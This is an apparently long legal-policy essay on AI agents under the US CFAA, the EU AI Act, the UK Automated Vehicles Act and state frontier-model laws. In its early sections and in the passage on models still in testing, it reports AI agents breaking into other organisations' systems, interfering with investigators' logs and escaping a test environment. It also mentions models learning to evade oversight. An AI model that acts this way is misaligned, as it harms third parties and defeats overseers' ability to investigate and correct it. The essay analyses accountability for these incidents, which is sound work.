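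Bailey doubted that amending the CFAA would help, partly because such laws are supposed to be technology-neutral. But Congress could close much of the gap with a neutral amendment that punishes anyone who runs software while consciously ignoring a serious risk that it will enter other people's computers without authorisation. That would cover OpenAI, or a student who released a program like Morris's, if they were reckless, and no court would have to decide what an AI agent is. It would not cover a developer that was merely careless, so whether Congress should choose this version depends mainly on how much care it wants to demand.

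Some legislators would rather regulate the technology itself. Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) describes a House bill that would require developers to be able to shut down a model immediately.

### Ohm's testimony

Ohm, whose case against technology-neutral surveillance law is discussed above, testified at the same hearing as Painter. He told the senators that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in any of the long reports on the incident would produce something like a criminal indictment with a confession in it. The substitution makes this difference because the law can treat an employee's intentions as the company's but does not recognise software as having intentions.

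He was more confident about civil law. According to Roll Call, he called the common law "flexible and adaptable enough" for new situations, and named state tort law and the FTC's powers as possible routes to accountability. He considered the criminal intent requirement the weak point, because legislators had written it for human offenders. He also told Liu that relying on existing law would mean "a lot of confusing case law", and that a clearer statute would be better.

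LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm suggested amending the CFAA so that consumers could sue developers and deployers when an agent commits a cyberattack. He also recommended making both strictly liable for serious physical injury or death. Liu adds damage to critical infrastructure to the list.

Strict liability on those terms would probably not have helped Hugging Face, because nobody was hurt and a model-sharing platform may not count as critical infrastructure. His proposed right to sue would be more useful to its customers if Congress also removed the need to prove intent.

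The CFAA's gap has prompted the kind of reconsideration that Ohm hoped for in 2010, with Hawley and Murphy announcing their bill less than three months after the break-in. But Ohm had defended such gaps in surveillance law, where they restrain the government, whereas the CFAA's gap benefits companies whose agents hack other people. He told the senators that they could not wait years for a complete system of AI law.

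### Finding out what the agents did

The mental element matters only if someone discovers the intrusion and traces it to a company. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not say publicly until 21 July that its agents were responsible. Two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models entered had not noticed, according to Cohen and colleagues. Senator Andy Kim, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, worried that many incidents never become public. According to Painter's testimony, the agents had tried to interfere with logs that investigators would need.

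Two experts quoted by Common Dreams, Arnold and Llerena, argue that no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate such an incident. To their knowledge, the only people who have examined the break-in did so with OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body that could compel documents and testimony and bring in outside specialists such as METR. None of the three parts of the Hawley and Murphy bill that 葉 describes would create such a body.

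California has since shown how much compulsory powers can help. Bonta's office announced an investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September. By mid-November it alleged about three times as many incidents as the company had publicly disclosed. The state could demand that information under general consumer law, but it first had to know there was something to investigate, which it learned because Hugging Face had caught the intruders.

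## The EU AI Act: a neutral definition with a computing threshold added

In 2021, the European Commission presented its proposed Artificial Intelligence Act as technology-neutral, although the Act covers only AI and not ordinary software. The Commission meant that the law would treat every technique for building AI alike, and that a company's duties would depend mainly on what its system was for.

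Article 3(1) defines an AI system by what it does. The system must be able to work with some autonomy, and must infer from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions that can affect its surroundings. It may also adapt after release. The 2021 proposal relied on a list of techniques, including machine learning and statistical methods, but the final article has no such list.

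This definition easily covers agents, although the EU settled it before companies sold many of them. Nannini and colleagues find that agents satisfy every part of it, whether or not they ask permission before each action. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* also says that the existing definitions cover agents, although agents are not a separate category.

Industry groups and many national governments wanted a narrower definition based on machine learning. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued that the broad version was not technology-neutral because it burdened systems that needed no special law. The Act does treat AI differently from other software. It covers a program that learns from past examples which job applicants to reject, but may not cover a spreadsheet that rejects the same people using a fixed formula. However, a definition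 limited to machine learning would also have discriminated between AI techniques. To treat all hiring software alike, legislators would have had to regulate the hiring decision itself, as the GDPR does with its right concerning automated decisions.

The Act sorts AI systems into four tiers by use. It bans a few practices, such as some kinds of social scoring. It allows high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, if companies meet duties on risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Chatbots and some other systems need only meet transparency rules, such as telling people that they are dealing with AI. Most other systems have no duties specific to their tier. An agent that screens CVs can therefore be subject to all the high-risk duties, while one that uses the same model to summarise meetings has almost none.

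### General-purpose models and the 2023 compromise

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, did not fit this scheme. The model behind it could write a poem, screen job applicants or explain a diagnosis, and OpenAI did not choose among these uses. The 2021 proposal had no rules for such models, so legislators considered placing duties on their developers.

In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy objected to separate tiers of rules for models, arguing that they would break the principle of technology neutrality. They wanted the Act to regulate "the application of AI and not the technology as such". DOT Europe, a trade group for internet companies, made a similar complaint.

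Rules for models departed from the Act's original design. But if duties depended only on use, the company best placed to find a dangerous flaw in a model might have no duty to look for it. A small firm that built a recruitment tool on the model would then have to manage a risk it could not detect or fix.

The compromise created a new category, the general-purpose AI model, with two levels of duty. Every provider must supply technical documentation, follow EU copyright law and publish a summary of the model's training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. A provider whose model poses "systemic risk", meaning that its advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm, must also test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. According to the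 European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the law regulates systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities.

This departure from neutrality widened the Act's reach. Without it, the developer of a model used in thousands of agents would have had no duties unless it also supplied a system for a regulated use. The specific rule filled a gap in the neutral scheme, although opponents of such rules usually warn that they leave too much out. The repair was also easier because the gap appeared while the Act was still a bill. Negotiators agreed on it about a year after ChatGPT's release, whereas telecoms law took far longer to adapt to Gmail.

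### Calculating the threshold

Engineers usually estimate training compute by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, then by 6. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. Engineers multiply by 6 because the computer performs about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how the parameter should change.

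For a model with 400 billion parameters (4 × 10¹¹) and 15 trillion training tokens (1.5 × 10¹³), the estimate is:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is 3.6 times the threshold, so the Act presumes systemic risk. If the developer had stopped after 4 trillion tokens, the total would have been 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the threshold. It would have crossed the threshold at about 4.2 trillion tokens, although the model does not suddenly become dangerous at that point.

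A threshold is still useful because developers can make this calculation before training starts, when nobody can test what the model will be able to do. A developer must notify the Commission once it expects to exceed the threshold. It can then argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can change the figure without a new Act. Some American laws use similar thresholds.

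### What training compute misses

Suppose two firms use the version of the model that falls just below the threshold. One offers it as a chatbot. The other gives it a browser, memory that lasts between sessions and permission to run programs, and lets it work on a problem all night. The second system can do far more, but the training compute is the same for both.

The threshold also doesn't count the computation used to run a model after training. A model of this size needs roughly 8 × 10¹¹ operations to produce one token, or 8 × 10¹⁷ for a million tokens, which is about one twelve-millionth of its training compute. Yet extra running time can make an agent more successful. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a March 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute, which found higher success rates on hacking tasks when testers allowed AI systems a larger computing budget.

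Under guidelines from the Commission, a firm that modifies someone else's model through further training becomes the provider of a general-purpose model if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the smaller model above, that threshold is 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Nannini and colleagues report criticism that this test covers both too much and too little. The test is not binding on courts.

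One of the Act's two partial remedies is that the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and it says that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive. But officials must first notice the model, and they may never have heard of the firm that turned it into a powerful agent.

The other remedy is to test the models that do exceed the threshold. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how providers can meet their duties. It asks them to test models as part of an agent that pursues a goal over time, with tools and surrounding software. They must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; attacks on computer systems; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Gardhouse and colleagues consider this approach comparatively comprehensive and adaptable, and better suited to agents than the Act's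 own measures of accuracy and consistency.

The Act uses compute to decide which developers must carry out expensive tests, and those tests can examine how the model behaves as an agent. Osmond and Jego's objection to compute thresholds, that computing power does not make a system an agent, therefore only partly applies to the Act. The Code's weakness is that it lets providers choose the methods they consider "appropriate". By mid-2026, 24 providers had signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta had refused.

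### When is an agent high-risk?

An AI system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, that already needs an independent safety check. Otherwise its intended use must appear in Annex III, a list covering eight areas, including employment, education, essential services and critical infrastructure. The table applies these rules to four agents.

| Agent | Is it high-risk? | Reason |
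|---|---|---|
| The retailer's hiring agent | Yes | Annex III lists recruitment |
| The agent that builds a website | No | Annex III does not list this use |
| The landlord's maintenance agent | Probably not | Annex III does not list property maintenance, and nobody supplied the agent as a safety device |
| A general-purpose assistant | It depends on how the provider presents it | It could perform both listed and unlisted tasks |

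The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, explains how to classify a general-purpose assistant. If a provider presents its system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as intended. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising suggests otherwise. A company that sells a personal assistant would therefore have to clearly exclude tasks such as screening job applicants in all its materials, or meet the high-risk duties.

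Two other points in the drafts would close loopholes. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk, so the retailer could not avoid the duties by having a manager click "approve". Enzai, an AI governance company, reads the drafts as treating an agent and the other agents it directs as a single system. If that reading is correct, the retailer could not avoid the duties by dividing recruitment among five agents either.

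The Act has a larger gap. Its tiers depend on what an agent is for, but the landlord's agent was dangerous because of the equipment it could reach. The Commission can add uses to Annex III, but only within the eight existing areas. Nannini and colleagues examined the other EU laws that might apply before such an agent goes on sale, and they conclude that general product safety law probably does not cover standalone software. The Cyber Resilience Act does, but it requires protection against attackers, and an agent can harm people without being attacked. The tenant would have to rely on liability law after the poisoning, whereas a rule for agents able to change safety equipment would have applied beforehand.

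Even the listed uses leave some doubt. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40 per cent of 106 AI uses. The EU had not yet finished the Act, so the share may be lower now. But some cases are still unclear, such as whether an agent that trains a company's own staff belongs to the category of education and vocational training.

### Who is the provider?

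Suppose the retailer buys its hiring agent from a software company, which built the agent on another developer's model. The model's developer has the duties for general-purpose models. The software company, as provider of the high-risk system, has most of the duties for that system. The retailer, as deployer, must follow the instructions, monitor the agent, keep its logs and assign competent people to oversee it.

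The retailer's position changes if it screens applicants with a general assistant whose maker has excluded its use in recruitment. Under article 25, a firm becomes a system's provider if it changes the system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. The retailer would then have to assess and document a system it didn't build.

The EU amended article 25 in 2026 to make this easier. The original provider must now share technical documentation and known weaknesses, and give the new provider access for testing. But as Gardhouse and colleagues explain, the original provider is exempt if it clearly specified that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use. The statement that keeps an assistant out of the high-risk tier could also free its maker from helping a customer who ignores that statement. That seems fair to the maker, but leaves the retailer with duties it probably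 can't perform. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on article 25.

Companies that supply an agent's tools may have no role under the Act. A firm that runs a payment service or a database does not become a model provider or a system provider just because an agent uses its product. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the Act relies mainly on contracts to get information from such firms. Contracts will not help much when an agent finds a new tool halfway through a task.

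### Oversight when nobody approves each step

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The article does not require anyone to approve every action, but oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

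Nannini and colleagues would decide case by case when a person has to step in. Reviewing a reversible action afterwards may be enough, but an irreversible one may need approval first if the remaining risk is too great. The hiring agent could search the web without permission but would need a manager's approval before sending rejection emails. It could keep arranging interviews while it waits, because only the steps that depend on the manager's answer need to pause.

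They also argue that a written instruction is not a safety control. A model may have learned to evade oversight from examples in its training data, or because its training rewarded behaviour that happened to involve evasion. The limits must be built into the software around the model, so that an agent that summarises emails, for instance, is technically unable to send or delete them. This is sound advice, but such limits can fail too, as they did before the break-in at Hugging Face.

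Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that article 14 suits agents, because it assumes that people can follow what a system is doing as it happens and that a stop button will halt it "in a safe state". If a manager stops the hiring agent after it has sent 300 rejections, the applicants have already received them. Someone also has to foresee a problem to specify a trigger for an automatic shutdown.

Gardhouse and colleagues find a further gap in how the Act divides oversight between providers and deployers. Providers may leave some oversight measures for deployers to carry out, but the Act does not expressly oblige deployers to do so. It requires them only to follow the instructions for use and to assign competent staff. Gardhouse and colleagues think this general duty does not clearly extend to complex oversight arrangements. A court might disagree, since providers could hardly rely on deployers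 to carry out measures that deployers were free to ignore.

### When changed behaviour becomes a new product

Before releasing a high-risk system, the provider must assess whether it meets the Act's requirements. The provider usually does this itself, without a regulator's approval. If someone later makes a "substantial modification", the system needs a new assessment. Article 3(23) defines such a modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose.

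This works well for a software update, which happens on a particular day. Agents can change without an update. Suppose the hiring agent remembers which candidates managers choose. After six months it has begun to favour people who live near the shop, although nobody has altered its software or its model. Nannini and colleagues distinguish three situations that bear on this case:

- If the provider foresaw and tested the behaviour, there is no substantial modification. This can include choosing among documented tools or using information from earlier in a session.
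- If the agent keeps training its own model on new data, and the provider had not assessed this, the resulting changes may be substantial modifications.
- If the agent's behaviour drifts in ways nobody planned, for example through accumulated memories or unexpected combinations of tools, the provider may not be able to tell whether it still matches the system it assessed.

The preference for local candidates probably belongs in the last group. To detect it, the provider would have to save regular copies of the agent's memory, tools and permissions, and compare its recent rankings with those from the original tests. Without these records, the provider could not tell a lasting change from ordinary variation between runs.

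Nannini and colleagues conclude that companies cannot lawfully sell high-risk agents in the EU if they cannot trace this kind of drift. A company that doesn't know how its agent has changed cannot show that the agent is still accurate, robust and under human control.

### The delay to the high-risk duties

Nannini and colleagues published their paper in April 2026, when the duties for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the AI Omnibus, came into force on 27 July. According to the National Law Review, it postponed the Annex III duties to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and machinery, moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. For most hiring agents, the conclusion about drifting agents is therefore a prediction about duties that will not apply until December 2027.

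Some of them may escape even then, because the Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market before a cut-off date, originally 2 August 2026, unless their design later changes significantly. An agent's behaviour may change a great deal through its own memories without anyone redesigning it, so on a literal reading it could keep its exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

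The Act's reliance on general wording helped cause the delay. Article 15, for example, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and leaves the details to technical standards, which European standards bodies write with heavy involvement from industry. Those standards were late, which Gardhouse and colleagues describe as a key reason for the delay. This is a drawback of the layered approach that Koops recommends, because companies could not tell what to do until the standards bodies had written the details. The duties for general-purpose models, which legislators added last, have applied since August 2025.

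The Commission's guidance on agents is also unfinished. According to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), the Commission planned to adopt the final high-risk guidelines by the end of 2026. It describes its thinking on agents as "only preliminary" and has invited bids for technical work on evaluating agents' safety and security.

### Two readings of the Act

Nannini and colleagues wrote for companies that have to comply with the Act, and Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt mainly for policymakers, which explains much of the difference in tone. Both teams accept that the Act covers agents. They also hold that an agent's risks depend on its tools, permissions and setting, and that overseers currently lack much of the information they need.

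The two groups disagree about what follows when an agent cannot meet a requirement. Nannini and colleagues treat drift as an engineering problem that the law has exposed, and think the Act is right to keep an agent off the market if the company can't trace how it has changed. Gardhouse and colleagues count the difficulty against the Act. They call it misguided to assume that regulators can trace a risk to one product, assess it at one moment and assign it to a fixed set of companies.

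The fact that some products fail a requirement does not by itself make it a poor fit. A braking standard, for example, rightly excludes cars without brakes. This supports Nannini and colleagues on drift, since a company can limit what its agent remembers or keep the records that would reveal a change. If this makes the agent less useful, that may be a reasonable trade-off for letting it decide who gets a job interview.

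Gardhouse and colleagues have a stronger case on accuracy. Their example is an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance and has to balance need, efficiency and local policy. No answer is simply correct, so there is no standard for measuring the agent's accuracy, and better logs would not provide one. The hiring agent has the same problem when it judges "relevant experience". The Act's treatment of accuracy suits tasks with correct answers, but many agents perform tasks without them.

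The papers differ less on continuous change than their conclusions suggest. Nannini and colleagues concede that nobody has yet published adequate methods for measuring drift in multi-agent systems. They also think the deepest tension in the EU's framework is the mismatch between product rules built around separate events and agents that change continuously. If companies can measure drift reliably by December 2027, Nannini and colleagues' reading will look right. If no useful agent can meet the requirement, legislators will have to choose between relaxing it and keeping such agents out of high-risk work.

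Neither paper argues for a separate statute for agents. Gardhouse and colleagues would rather give regulators more expertise and ongoing information about how agents behave in practice, and would also draw on areas such as contract and tort law.

### Models still in testing

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gained its main enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand access to a model, evaluate it, require changes and restrict or recall it. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit had 36 staff. By comparison, METR employs about 30 people, focused on the risks of agents built on the most advanced models. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the Office pays technical specialists much less than the UK's AI Security Institute does.

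The Office's powers took effect days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. The break-in had begun in an internal test, which raised the question of whether the Act covers such tests. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports the Commission's position that a provider's duties apply throughout a model's life, starting with its large initial training run. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts have no clear consensus on how the Office's powers apply to unreleased models. The Act is product legislation, and many of its rules depend on "placing on the market" or "putting into service".

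The power to withdraw a model from sale is of little use if the model is not on sale. The duty to assess and reduce risks seems more relevant, because it covers risks from a model's development. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin suggested to Soares that regulators should specify which precautions they can require, such as cutting off internet access until a company has fixed a safety problem. He also warned that a company facing a restriction could claim to have shut down the model and moved to another.

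The Office also depends on companies to report what happens in their tests. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required about a May 2026 incident, in which its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November.

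## The UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024: a law written for one capability

Traffic law is mostly technology-neutral, but it puts the duty on the driver, and a self-driving car may not have a driver.

Police in San Bruno, California, ran into this problem in September 2025, when they stopped a driverless Waymo taxi that had made an illegal U-turn in front of them. Newsday reports that they wrote no ticket because their "citation books don't have a box for 'robot'". Jalopnik's *Police Can't Ticket Driverless Waymo For Illegal U-Turn* quotes a local sergeant as saying that state law let officers cite only human drivers for moving violations.

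California did define the "operator" of an autonomous vehicle with nobody in the driver's seat as whoever causes the technology to engage. That might have helped, but the definition applies only to the part of the vehicle code on autonomous vehicles. In April 2024, the California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *AB 1777 (Ting)* (2024) noted that San Francisco's police were unsure whether they could issue a ticket for a driverless car's moving violation, or who should receive it.

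The bill before the committee, AB 1777, would have sent the ticket to the manufacturer. Jasperson (2024), writing for the state's Judicial Council, objected that traffic penalties are designed for individuals. If a driver ignores a ticket, the state can suspend her licence or collect the money from her wages, but it is not clear how either would work against a company.

Legislators then removed the courts from the process. Under the final law, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 1777 (Autonomous vehicles)* (2024), an officer can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", which the manufacturer must send to the Department of Motor Vehicles within 72 hours. California enacted the law in September 2024, a year before the San Bruno stop, but it was not due to take effect until 1 July 2026, according to the Miami Herald.

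The section on notices contains no fine, so a human driver may have to pay for a U-turn that costs a taxi company nothing directly. However, the rules in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) let the department limit a company's fleet size, speed or operating area when public safety requires it, which could cost the company far more than a ticket.

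The UK tried to write a complete scheme in advance, whereas California was fixing its law while driverless taxis were already carrying paying passengers. The UK Act followed a four-year review by the Law Commissions, which advise on law reform in England and Wales and in Scotland.

### The self-driving test

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lets the government authorise a vehicle that passes the "self-driving test". To pass, the vehicle must have a feature designed to let it travel autonomously, and it must be capable of doing so safely and legally.

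Under the Act, a vehicle travels autonomously if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the car or the road in order to step in immediately. The law firm Slaughter and May concludes that "hands off, eyes on" systems should not count as autonomous, because the person behind the wheel has to keep watching. The Act defines travelling "legally" as travelling with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic rules.

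A car can pass the test in some places and conditions but not in others. The authorisation must specify the feature that drives the car, how a person switches it on and off, and where and when it may operate. A car might have permission to drive itself on motorways but not in city centres.

The minister must judge safety using a statement of principles, which must aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and for safer roads overall. The June 2026 draft, in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), sets the standard at the level of such drivers and no higher. The department argues that this standard is already higher than that of the average driver, because the average includes people who are tired, distracted or drunk.

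Its consultations produced no clear definition of a careful and competent driver, but people could easily describe how one behaves. The draft therefore relies mainly on five kinds of behaviour: controlling the vehicle, dealing with hazards, obeying traffic rules, interacting with other road users and adapting to conditions. British officials have already adapted the driving examiners' framework to assess automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a stricter benchmark, a driver good enough to start training as an examiner.

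### Who answers for the driving

Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", which could be the carmaker or the software developer. The entity must be reputable, financially sound and competent, and is responsible for making sure the car continues to pass the test.

The Act deals with the absence of a driver by using a hypothetical one. A vehicle commits a "traffic infraction" if it does something that would be an offence had a person been in control, on the assumption that nothing can be proved about that person's state of mind. A car can therefore commit an infraction by speeding, which is an offence whether or not the driver meant to speed, but not by doing something that is an offence only if the driver intended it.

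The government can respond to an infraction by ordering the entity to prevent similar ones, compensate other road users or pay a penalty. It can also suspend or withdraw the car's authorisation. It does not have to show that anyone at the company was careless or intended the infraction. Under a hacking law written this way, the government could have acted against OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face without investigating what its staff knew.

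These sanctions are civil. Under the Act, the company and its managers can be criminally punished mainly for what people do, such as giving the government false safety information or withholding information it requires. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or 14 if the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of the kind of incident that later killed or seriously injured someone. A company can defend itself by proving that it took all reasonable precautions. This is still a demanding standard for a serious crime, but it applies to reports that people wrote and could have checked rather than to manoeuvres that nobody chose.

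For a taxi with nobody able to take the wheel, the Act also requires a licensed operator, who must detect and deal with problems during the journey. The authorised self-driving entity avoids sanctions for an infraction if the operator's breach of its duties was the only cause.

In a private car, the "user-in-charge" is the person who could take control but is not doing so. Suppose a woman reads a book while her authorised car drives her home. The table shows when she would still be responsible.

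| What happens | Is she responsible? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The car changes lanes dangerously | No | She is immune from offences that arise from how the car drives |
| She is drunk | Yes | The immunity does not cover the driver's condition |
| The car asks her to take over and she ignores it | Yes, once the notice period ends | The immunity then lapses, unless the car fails to handle her silence safely, as its authorisation requires |
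| She has tampered with the car so that it drives itself on roads where it has no authorisation | Yes | The immunity does not protect deliberate interference |
| The car uses a toll road and nobody pays | Yes | Tolls remain her responsibility |

The user-in-charge therefore keeps the duties that she can still perform. The Act also requires the authorities to ensure that she can perceive a request to take over and has enough time to prepare, and that the car keeps driving safely in the meantime.

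### Insurance, investigation and advertising

If a self-driving car injures a motorcyclist, the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* makes the car's insurer pay. The motorcyclist must show that the car caused the accident while driving itself, but doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. The insurer can reduce the payment if the motorcyclist was partly to blame.

The insurer can then recover the money from anyone else who would have been liable to the injured man, such as the manufacturer under product liability law. Any argument about defects and causation falls to an insurer with lawyers and perhaps dozens of similar claims, rather than to him. If the insurer cannot prove its case, it bears the loss and can charge higher premiums for that model. The rule covers death, injury and property damage, but not purely financial loss.

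The 2024 Act also creates inspectors who investigate incidents to find their causes without assigning blame. They can require people to hand over information and can search premises, usually with a warrant. The government can also require companies to collect data and share it with officials or insurers.

The advertising rules cover cars that fall just short of the test. The government can reserve certain words for authorised vehicles, and a business commits an offence if its marketing is likely to confuse people about whether an unauthorised car can drive itself. The driver of an unauthorised car is still responsible for everything it does, so an advertisement that persuades her to stop watching the road could lead her to commit a crime.

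A company also cannot avoid the scheme by sending out a driverless car without authorisation. The Act makes it an offence to use a vehicle on the road with nobody in a position to control it, unless it is using an authorised feature under a licensed operator. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or life if the vehicle kills someone.

### Progress by late 2026

No vehicle has yet been through this process. The minister cannot authorise one until Parliament has approved the safety principles. Lightwood (2026) told Parliament in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* that the government would submit them in 2027. The law firm CMS expects the Act to be fully in operation in the second half of that year.

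The Act has a separate permit system for passenger services, which also covers trials. A permit exempts a service from taxi and bus law. In London, the government needs Transport for London's consent to grant one, according to the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026). Wayve and Uber had launched a human-supervised taxi service in the city by early September, according to Wilson's *UK Automated Vehicles Bill and Autonomous Taxi* (2026). As of October, no company had launched a fully driverless passenger service in Europe.

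The evidence that such cars are safe comes mostly from the United States. The Department for Transport cites Waymo research covering 56.7 million driverless miles, which found 85 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes. The London Assembly Transport Committee was not convinced that American results would apply to London's complex roads. Its caution is reasonable, and the Act can allow for it because a car must pass the test for each place where it will drive.

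### One capability, any technology

The Act is capability-specific because its main duties depend on whether a car can drive safely and legally without a person watching. It is also technology-neutral because it does not prescribe how the car does this, and it defines a feature only as "a combination of mechanical or electronic operations". A car that follows detailed rules written for every junction would take the same test as one that uses a single neural network trained on video.

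The draft principles preserve this choice by focusing on behaviour. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), the government did not think explainability needed a separate principle. A rule requiring every car to explain its decisions might favour hand-written software over neural networks, even though it would sound neutral. Without such a rule, however, investigators may find out what a car did but not why it did it.

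Examiners can watch a finished car on a road or in a simulator, so the UK's law, unlike the EU AI Act, does not need a proxy such as training compute. This should protect the UK law from the fate of Utah's signature law, which depended on one technique. The test may still not work, and there will be no evidence either way until the government has authorised some cars.

The Act is not neutral between people and machines, since it expects an automated car to drive better than the average person. It also leaves a gap for cars that do nearly all the driving but need someone to watch. That person remains fully responsible, although people find it hard to concentrate when they have nothing to do. A manufacturer might prefer to keep its cars in this category.

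Employers have a similar reason to keep a manager clicking "approve", but a rejected job applicant may lose a safeguard as a result. By contrast, if a car needs a human monitor, traffic law still holds that person responsible for the driving.

### Classifying AI agents by autonomy

*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief that the European think tank Interface produced with the Ada Lovelace Institute, proposes a similar approach for agents in general. It sets out five levels of autonomy based on how broad an agent's tasks are, who decides when and how it acts, and which tools it can use. Users would bear most of the liability at levels 1 and 2, and developers would bear more of it at higher levels, where users have less control. Courts could use the levels to decide how much care to expect from each side, and legislators could consider strict liability for agents at level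 5.

The 2024 Act contains no levels of autonomy, although the brief describes the UK's approach as based on them. California's code refers to the industry's numbered scale, while the UK has a single test. Under the Act, responsibility moves when someone switches an authorised feature on or off. A gradual scale would be harder for a court to apply. The brief itself includes level 3 in the shift of liability towards developers in one passage but leaves liability with the user in another.

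Even so, the principle that responsibility should follow control is sound. A user cannot review hundreds of steps a minute, so making her liable for each step her agent takes will not make her more careful. Interface would often hold the companies on the developer's side jointly responsible, including those that build the model and the software around it. The tenant poisoned after her landlord's agent switched off the alarms would then not have to find out which company's work had failed. If an insurer had to pay her first, as it would after a crash, she might not need to sue any of them.

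Liability that rises with autonomy would also give developers a reason to build in points where the agent must ask permission. This is easier for agents than for cars, because an agent waiting to send a payment can usually just not send it if the user doesn't respond, while a car on a motorway must still do something safe if its user ignores a request to take over.

The comparison is much weaker for setting a standard. Driving is difficult but bounded, because the car has to reach its destination without hitting anyone or breaking the rules of the road. It can also be compared with millions of human drivers, whom examiners know how to assess. A general agent might book a holiday and then screen job applicants. No single human benchmark covers both tasks, and screening often has no agreed right answer. Interface acknowledges that cars operate in a more bounded domain and that measuring an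 agent's autonomy is an open research problem.

It is also harder to tell who controls an agent. The owner of an authorised car cannot lawfully extend the area in which it drives itself, but the landlord decided what his agent could reach. He gave it more tools by connecting it to the alarms and more freedom by not requiring approval. Both choices would move the agent up the scale and, if a court applied the levels mechanically, reduce his share of the liability. Interface recognises this danger and would still require users to choose and oversee their agents carefully.

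The UK can excuse the woman reading her book while her car drives itself because the government will have tested the car and approved it for that road. Nobody has approved the landlord's AI agent for any task, and giving users of such agents the same immunity without requiring authorisation would protect people who had no good reason to trust their agents.

Legislators could instead copy the whole scheme for one capability at a time, and making purchases is a plausible candidate. A tester could check whether an agent stays within its budget and obeys instructions not to buy, and could compare it with a careful human buyer. A named company would answer for purchases outside those limits, and an insurer could refund the customer first. Such a law would have covered the unwanted $30 shirt, which the insurance rule for cars would not.

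But an assistant that shops, screens job applicants and adjusts building equipment would need a separate test for each task, and perhaps new tests whenever its developer replaced the model. The UK will have taken about three years from passing the Act to settle its safety principles, even though examiners have assessed driving for decades.

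## Laws and bills aimed at frontier models and AI agents

The UK could write a law for one capability, driving, because examiners already knew how to judge it. American legislators had no comparable test for AI models, so they began with what was easier to measure, such as how much computation went into a model and how much money its developer earns. By December 2026 three states had passed laws on "frontier" models, the most advanced general-purpose ones. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported in July that Congress had several bills but no agreed approach.

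### Size: the laws of California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens is well over the EU's threshold, but it would need about 42 trillion tokens to reach California's.

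The statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) has two levels of duty. Anyone who trains a frontier model must publish basic facts about it, such as its intended uses, by the time of release. They must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk.

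The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but the penalty section covers only these large developers. A start-up that had raised billions but earned little could train a frontier model, fail to report an incident and face no penalty under that section.

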